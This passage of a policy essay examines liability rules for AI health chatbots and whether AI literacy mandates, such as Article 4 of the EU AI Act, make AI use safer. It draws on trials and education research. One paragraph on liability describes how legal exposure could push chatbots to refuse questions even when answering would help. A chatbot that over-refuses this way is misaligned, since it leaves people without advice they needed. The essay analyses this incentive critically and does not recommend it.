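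Proposals in Congress differ on who should pay when AI causes harm. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if the developers disclose its limits. That protection relies on the professional's domain knowledge, so it can't serve as a template for products that lay people use alone.

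Utah has used a contract instead. It bars Nolla's terms of service from limiting the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and it requires Nolla to submit the terms to the state for review. OpenAI's terms leave the risk of such harm with the user.

### What could go wrong with liability

Companies might delay useful products or keep them off the market. Delay harms patients too. The FDA approved the pill now sold as Opill for prescription use in 1973 but didn't allow its sale without a prescription until 2023. In that time, some people who could have used such a pill safely had no easy access to a doctor. A health chatbot may likewise do the most good for people who would otherwise get no advice.

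Liability may also make chatbots refuse more questions. An injured user can point to a harmful answer in the transcript, but someone who received no answer will rarely sue, even if advice would have saved them. Companies would have a reason to refuse even when answering would do more good than harm. Courts could reduce this incentive by treating an unhelpful refusal as a possible defect in a product sold for health advice. Regulators who test chatbots could also count a refusal as a failure when the user needed an answer.

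Proving the cause of an injury may be the hardest problem. Suppose that among 10,000 older people who ask a chatbot about painkillers, 10 would have kidney damage whatever it told them, and bad advice raises the number to 16. The advice caused six of the injuries, but nobody can tell which six. For any one of the 16 people, the chance that the advice caused the damage is 6 ÷ 16, or 37.5%. A court that requires proof that the advice more likely than not caused the injury could reject all 16 claims, and the company would pay nothing for the six injuries it caused.

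Transcripts help claimants because they show what the user asked and what the chatbot answered. The EU directive also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link, but the claimant still has to show that the defect or link is likely. In the kidney example, 37.5% might not count as likely.

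The United States found another solution for vaccines after lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the market in the 1980s. In 1986, Congress created a compensation fund, financed by a small tax on each dose. If an injury on the programme's list appears within a set time after vaccination, officials generally presume that the vaccine caused it. A similar fund for health chatbots could compensate people without long trials and leave companies freer to offer advice. But it would need a comparable list of injuries, which would be easier to write for overdoses than for illnesses that a chatbot failed to recognise. A flat tax on every conversation would also charge careful and careless companies the same, so the fund would have to vary its charges with each company's safety record to preserve companies' incentive to make their chatbots ask about the water tablet.

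## Do AI literacy mandates make use safer?

Besides making companies pay for harm, lawmakers have tried to improve AI literacy, the knowledge and skills people need to use AI sensibly. Teaching it would make AI use safer if it changed what people do with an AI's answers and reached the people most likely to be misled.

### What Article 4 requires

The best-known mandate is Article 4 of the EU's AI Act. It binds providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work. The original wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 4*, applied from February 2, 2025, and required both groups to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else using AI on their behalf. The Act didn't specify what level would be sufficient.

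The EU softened the duty in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify its digital laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but it doesn't require them to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual." The change took effect on July 27, 2026, three days after it appeared in the EU's Official Journal, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

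Under the old wording, an employer might have broken the law if its staff remained ignorant. Now it probably complies by offering a sensible course, even if nobody learns much from it. The EU dropped the stricter wording just before August 2026, when national authorities were due to start enforcing Article 4.

The European Union explained that strict obligations didn't suit every kind of organisation and were a particular burden on small companies. The Commission had wanted to go further, proposing in November 2025 to remove the companies' duty and have governments encourage AI literacy instead. In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus welcomed the duty's survival, but it offers free online courses in AI literacy and so has an interest in keeping the duty.

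Neither version covers the general public. The Act's definition of AI literacy mentions "affected persons", but Article 4 requires measures only for staff and others who work with AI on an organisation's behalf. A pharmacy that gives its pharmacists a chatbot must therefore support their AI literacy, but Article 4 doesn't require anyone to do the same for the woman with the sore knee if she uses that chatbot at home.

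### Programmes for workers and schoolchildren

American federal policy encourages AI literacy rather than requiring it. In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued *The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework*, voluntary guidance for employers, colleges and public agencies that design training. Its five content areas cover how AI works, what people use it for, how to direct it, how to evaluate its output and how to use it responsibly.

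Some states go further by moving to require AI literacy teaching in schools. *Maryland Moves To Make AI Literacy A Requirement For Public School Students* (Michelle, 2026) reports that a new state law will bring AI literacy into classroom teaching. In North Carolina, a bill to mandate teaching about AI had support from both parties in June, according to *Putting guardrails on AI in education* (Taylor and Denning, 2026). *K-12 AI Policy Compared* (Kessler, 2026) shows that policies differ widely across Maryland, Florida, California and Ohio.

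The European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, presented a joint framework for primary and secondary schools on June 18, 2026. The Commission describes it as a common reference, so countries do not have to follow it (*New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*). The framework, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD / European Union, 2026), lists 19 competences, each with classroom activities at three levels. At the basic level of the first competence, children play "AI or Not", sorting examples such as smart home devices by whether they use AI.

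The OECD also plans to test such skills in 2029, when PISA, its international survey of 15-year-olds, will include media and AI literacy. ACER, the Australian organisation that will run it, says the survey will cover more than 90 countries and economies. A poor PISA ranking often puts pressure on a government to change its schools, though PISA can't force it to teach anything.

### How much of this is about how AI works?

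The table sorts the school framework's competences and the Labor Department's content areas by kind of expertise. Several fit more than one row, so the counts are approximate.

| Kind of expertise | School competences (of 19) | Labor Department areas (of 5) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of internals | 5 | 1 | Comparing fixed rules with systems that learn from data |
| Operating skill | 5 | 2 | Giving context and refining a request |
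| Domain knowledge | 0 | 0 | |
| Judgement of output | 3 | 1 | Deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an answer |
| None of the four | 6 | 1 | Energy use, bias, copyright, workplace rules |

Knowledge of how AI works internally makes up about a quarter of the school framework and a fifth of the Labor Department's. Some of it is quick to teach and useful to anyone, such as the fact that an AI can be confident and wrong. The Labor Department's framework also covers the difference between training a model and running it, which wouldn't help a user make a practical decision such as whether to take ibuprofen.

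Germany's regulator puts more emphasis on how AI works. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* suggests that companies first teach the basics of data and AI, including terms and history, and give an overview of the technologies. More advanced staff would then learn technical aspects of the systems they use. The list is optional and also covers risks and law, but it has no separate item on checking AI answers.

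Domain knowledge is missing because schools teach it in other subjects and workers are supposed to have it already. But many of the exercises in judgement depend on it. In one activity from the school framework, students check an AI's restaurant recommendations for a tourist visiting their home town. They can consult other sources, but they also know the town. They would have much less knowledge to draw on if the AI were recommending medicines.

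The planned PISA test seems closer to what a lay user needs. The first draft of the *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) Assessment Framework* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample task in which students analyse a news page in a simulated browser, where they can search for other sources and open them in new tabs. Testers can observe how students check a claim, which is better evidence than asking them whether they usually check.

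### Trials of AI literacy training

Few trials have measured whether AI literacy training changes people's later decisions, and the results so far are mostly discouraging. In a trial reported in 2025, Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru of the University of Tartu in Estonia randomly assigned final-year high school students to a control group or to a group that read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Both groups then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

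Students followed the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and reading the text made no clear difference to this. It did make them ignore more of the correct recommendations. A lesson can therefore make people more suspicious without making them better at judging which recommendations are correct, though a proper course might do better than a short text.

Indiscriminate suspicion also makes users reject more correct answers as AI improves. Suppose a course makes people reject an extra 5% of all answers, whether right or wrong. If half the answers are wrong, as in the experiment, half of those extra rejections are useful. If only 2% are wrong, 49 of every 50 reject a correct answer.

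More specific teaching has helped some people. In a 2022 experiment, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin gave people different tutorials before they made decisions with help from a machine-learning model. An interactive tutorial about that model reduced overreliance among people who were already good at the task. No tutorial changed how much the weaker performers relied on the model. Training like this could lower the average rate of bad outcomes while widening the gap between users.

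Longer training doesn't remove the problem either. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including lessons on evaluating AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others.

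Doctors in the trial had about half a working week of AI training, yet they still followed bad advice often enough to lower their scores substantially. Few mandates would give lay users nearly that much preparation. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

### Does AI literacy make people overconfident?

Daniela Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found a possible drawback of AI literacy in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. They had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population that worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People with higher AI literacy were more confident and less accurate in judging how well they did. A second study with 452 people gave similar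 results.

The finding doesn't show that teaching AI literacy causes overconfidence. Fernandes and colleagues had people rate their own AI literacy in a questionnaire, and someone who overestimates their knowledge of AI may well overestimate their test score too. Most participants also sent ChatGPT only one message per problem, so they had little chance to discover its mistakes. Still, the study is a good reason not to judge a course by how competent people feel afterwards.

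In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who knew less about AI were generally keener to use it. They drew on data from many countries and six further studies. People who knew less were more likely to see AI as magical, especially when it did something that seemed to require human qualities, such as writing a poem, but they didn't think it was more capable or more ethical. The pattern weakened or reversed for tasks that seemed less human.

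The two findings are compatible, because people can be wary of AI and still misjudge its answers. Tully and colleagues' results suggest that explaining how AI works could make some people less eager to use it. That would make them safer only if they gave up the uses that were bad for them. For example, someone who stopped asking a chatbot about medicines would be better off if they asked a pharmacist instead, but might not be if they asked nobody.

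### Lessons about money

Financial education has a much longer record than AI literacy training, and it also tries to prepare ordinary people for decisions about products they don't fully understand. A 2014 meta-analysis of 201 studies by Daniel Fernandes, John Lynch and Richard Netemeyer found that financial education explained only 0.1% of the variation in people's financial behaviour. The effects were weaker still among people on low incomes. Even courses with many hours of teaching had almost no effect on behaviour 20 months later.

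A later review by Tim Kaiser and colleagues (2022) was more positive. It combined 76 randomised experiments with more than 160,000 people. Financial education improved knowledge by about 0.2 standard deviations and behaviour by about 0.1. A gain of 0.1 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Kaiser and colleagues found no clear sign that the effects faded quickly, but few of the experiments followed people for long.

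These results are closer than they look, because an effect that explains 0.1% of the variation equals about 0.06 standard deviations if half the people in a study take a course. Both reviews suggest that a typical course helps a little. The later one is more convincing because it includes only randomised experiments. In that review, behaviour improved about half as much as knowledge, so a good exam result will tend to overstate how much a course changes behaviour.

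Evidence on education mandates is mixed. Shawn Cole, Anna Paulson and Gauri Kartini Shastry (2016) compared Americans whose states had required certain high school courses with those whose states hadn't. Required personal finance courses had no detectable effect on how people later managed their money, whereas extra mathematics did. But studies of newer personal finance requirements in Georgia, Idaho and Texas found that young adults there had better credit scores and missed fewer payments. The content and quality of a course probably matter more than whether a law requires it.

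### Lessons about checking claims

Teaching people to check what they read online is closer to teaching them to judge an AI's output. In a 2020 study, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed people a short list of tips for spotting false news. In the United States, the tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream news from false news by 26.5%. The effect was smaller but still present several weeks later. The tips had a smaller effect on educated internet users in India and none in a mostly rural sample there.

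Longer courses seem to work better, including for people with little schooling. In the Indian state of Bihar, an hour of training at home had no clear effect on average among 1,224 people. A later experiment there, which Priyadarshi Amar and colleagues published in 2025, involved more than 13,000 schoolchildren in 583 villages and gave some of them lessons over about four months. Those who had the lessons became better at telling true health claims from false ones, and still were four months later. They also became better at judging political claims, although the course was about health.

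Two related trials in Uganda show that the effects of some kinds of teaching last longer than others. Allen Nsangi and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 120 primary schools to teach as usual or to add nine 80-minute lessons on judging claims about medical treatments. Children learned, for example, that one person's recovery doesn't prove that a remedy works. In the other trial, parents listened to a podcast on the same subject.

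| Uganda | Gain in average test score | Gain a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Children, nine lessons | 20 points | about 17 points |
| Parents, podcast | about 16 points | about 7 points |

These are large gains, and the children kept most of theirs. But the tests covered the ideas the lessons taught, so they don't show that children made better decisions when they were ill. The claims were also simpler than a chatbot's answer, which can be well written, specific to the user and still wrong.

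### The case for a mandate

Designers can't foresee every use of a general chatbot, since a conversation about cake can turn to allergies. Supporters of mandates argue that users therefore need some ability to protect themselves. Training can provide that ability only if people apply it to situations their teachers didn't foresee either. The Bihar children did something similar when they applied lessons about health to politics, but no AI literacy trial described here has tested whether its participants can do this.

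Another argument is that citizens need to judge AI's role in public life. A voter may have to decide whether the police should use facial recognition, or whether a new data centre is worth the electricity and water it would use. Most of the six school competences that fit none of the four kinds of expertise are meant to prepare people for such judgements. Knowing how AI works internally is more useful here than it is for the woman with the sore knee, because someone who knows how skewed data can distort a system's results will ask better questions about a police database.

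This is a good reason to teach about AI in schools, even though the evidence on safety is weak. But it gives little reason to expect fewer accidents, because a student who can write an excellent essay on algorithmic bias could still accept a wrong drug dose from an AI system.

### The case against

Critics object that mandates shift responsibility to the people least able to bear it. This is mostly not true of Article 4, which places the duty on organisations. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care if it leads to harm. The objection applies more to the American guidance, in which the U.S. Department of Labor says workers "remain responsible for the decisions and outputs they produce" with AI tools. An employer could easily cite a completed course when blaming a worker for a mistake that better software would have prevented.

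Short courses may also be least useful to the people who most need them. The Purdue tutorials didn't help weaker performers, and the news tips didn't help rural Indians. The lessons in Bihar and Uganda show that teaching can help such people, but they took many hours of classroom time. A government that wants the same results would have to pay for similar teaching.

The objection that lessons go out of date is true of some lessons. In 2025 Katie Gray and colleagues gave people five minutes of training in the flaws of computer-generated faces, such as odd hairlines or the wrong number of teeth. Ordinary participants who were trained identified 51% of the fake faces, compared with 31% for those who weren't. That is a large gain for five minutes, but image generators keep improving, and people who look for these flaws will miss fakes that don't have them. Tips on wording requests can go out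 of date just as quickly. But the advice to ask a pharmacist before combining medicines was good long before chatbots existed, and it will probably still be good when the current ones have been replaced.

Critics also worry that mandates reward certificates instead of ability. Article 4 doesn't require a certificate, and the Bundesnetzagentur says so. The agency recommends that organisations record the content and length of their training and who took part, and that they check whether the training met its goals. But attendance is much easier to record than results, and the 2026 wording gives employers little legal reason to measure anything else. Swedish priests had a similar problem because they could mistake reciting for reading.

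A certificate could do harm if it made people more confident without making them more accurate. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues reported results that make this plausible, but they didn't study certificates, and finding out would require a controlled trial.

### What a narrower mandate would teach

A mandate limited to judging AI output would focus on when to accept an answer, when to check it and when to reject it. It would leave out the history of AI, the difference between training and running a model, and most advice about prompts. Schools could still teach these topics in computing or civics.

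Students could first sort questions by how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether they would notice the mistake. Where a mistake would be harmful and hard to notice, they would learn a fixed rule and a source to check with, such as a pharmacist for medicines or the tax office for a tax bill. They would also practise using these sources, because people are more likely to call a helpline if they have done it before.

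They would then work through a mixture of right and wrong answers, all equally well written, and estimate how likely each was to be right before checking it. Most would probably discover that they couldn't tell from the wording, which is more memorable than a warning that AI makes mistakes. Comparing their estimates with the results would also show them any overconfidence.

Teachers would need to score the exercise in a way that doesn't reward blanket suspicion. One simple measure is:

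*score = share of wrong answers rejected − share of right answers rejected*

A student's score is the share of wrong answers they reject minus the share of right answers they reject. A student who rejects 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones scores 60%, while one who rejects everything or accepts everything scores 0. By this measure, the text that Puppart and Aru gave their students probably did slight harm, because it increased only the share of right answers they rejected.

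For agents, the same lessons could teach students to refuse an action until they know whether they can undo it.

The evidence from Uganda and Bihar suggests that lessons should be spread over months. A government could test a sample of students a year after the course, using a current AI system and questions they hadn't practised, and compare them with students who hadn't yet taken it. If the trained students did no better, the government should change the course or drop the requirement.

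Even after a successful course, the woman with the sore knee wouldn't know to mention her water tablet. The rule to ask a pharmacist would protect her anyway, because the pharmacist would know to ask what else she takes. But she is seventy, and if she has retired, neither a school course nor Article 4 will reach her. She is more likely to hear the rule from the pharmacy that dispenses her lisinopril, or from the chatbot when she asks about ibuprofen.
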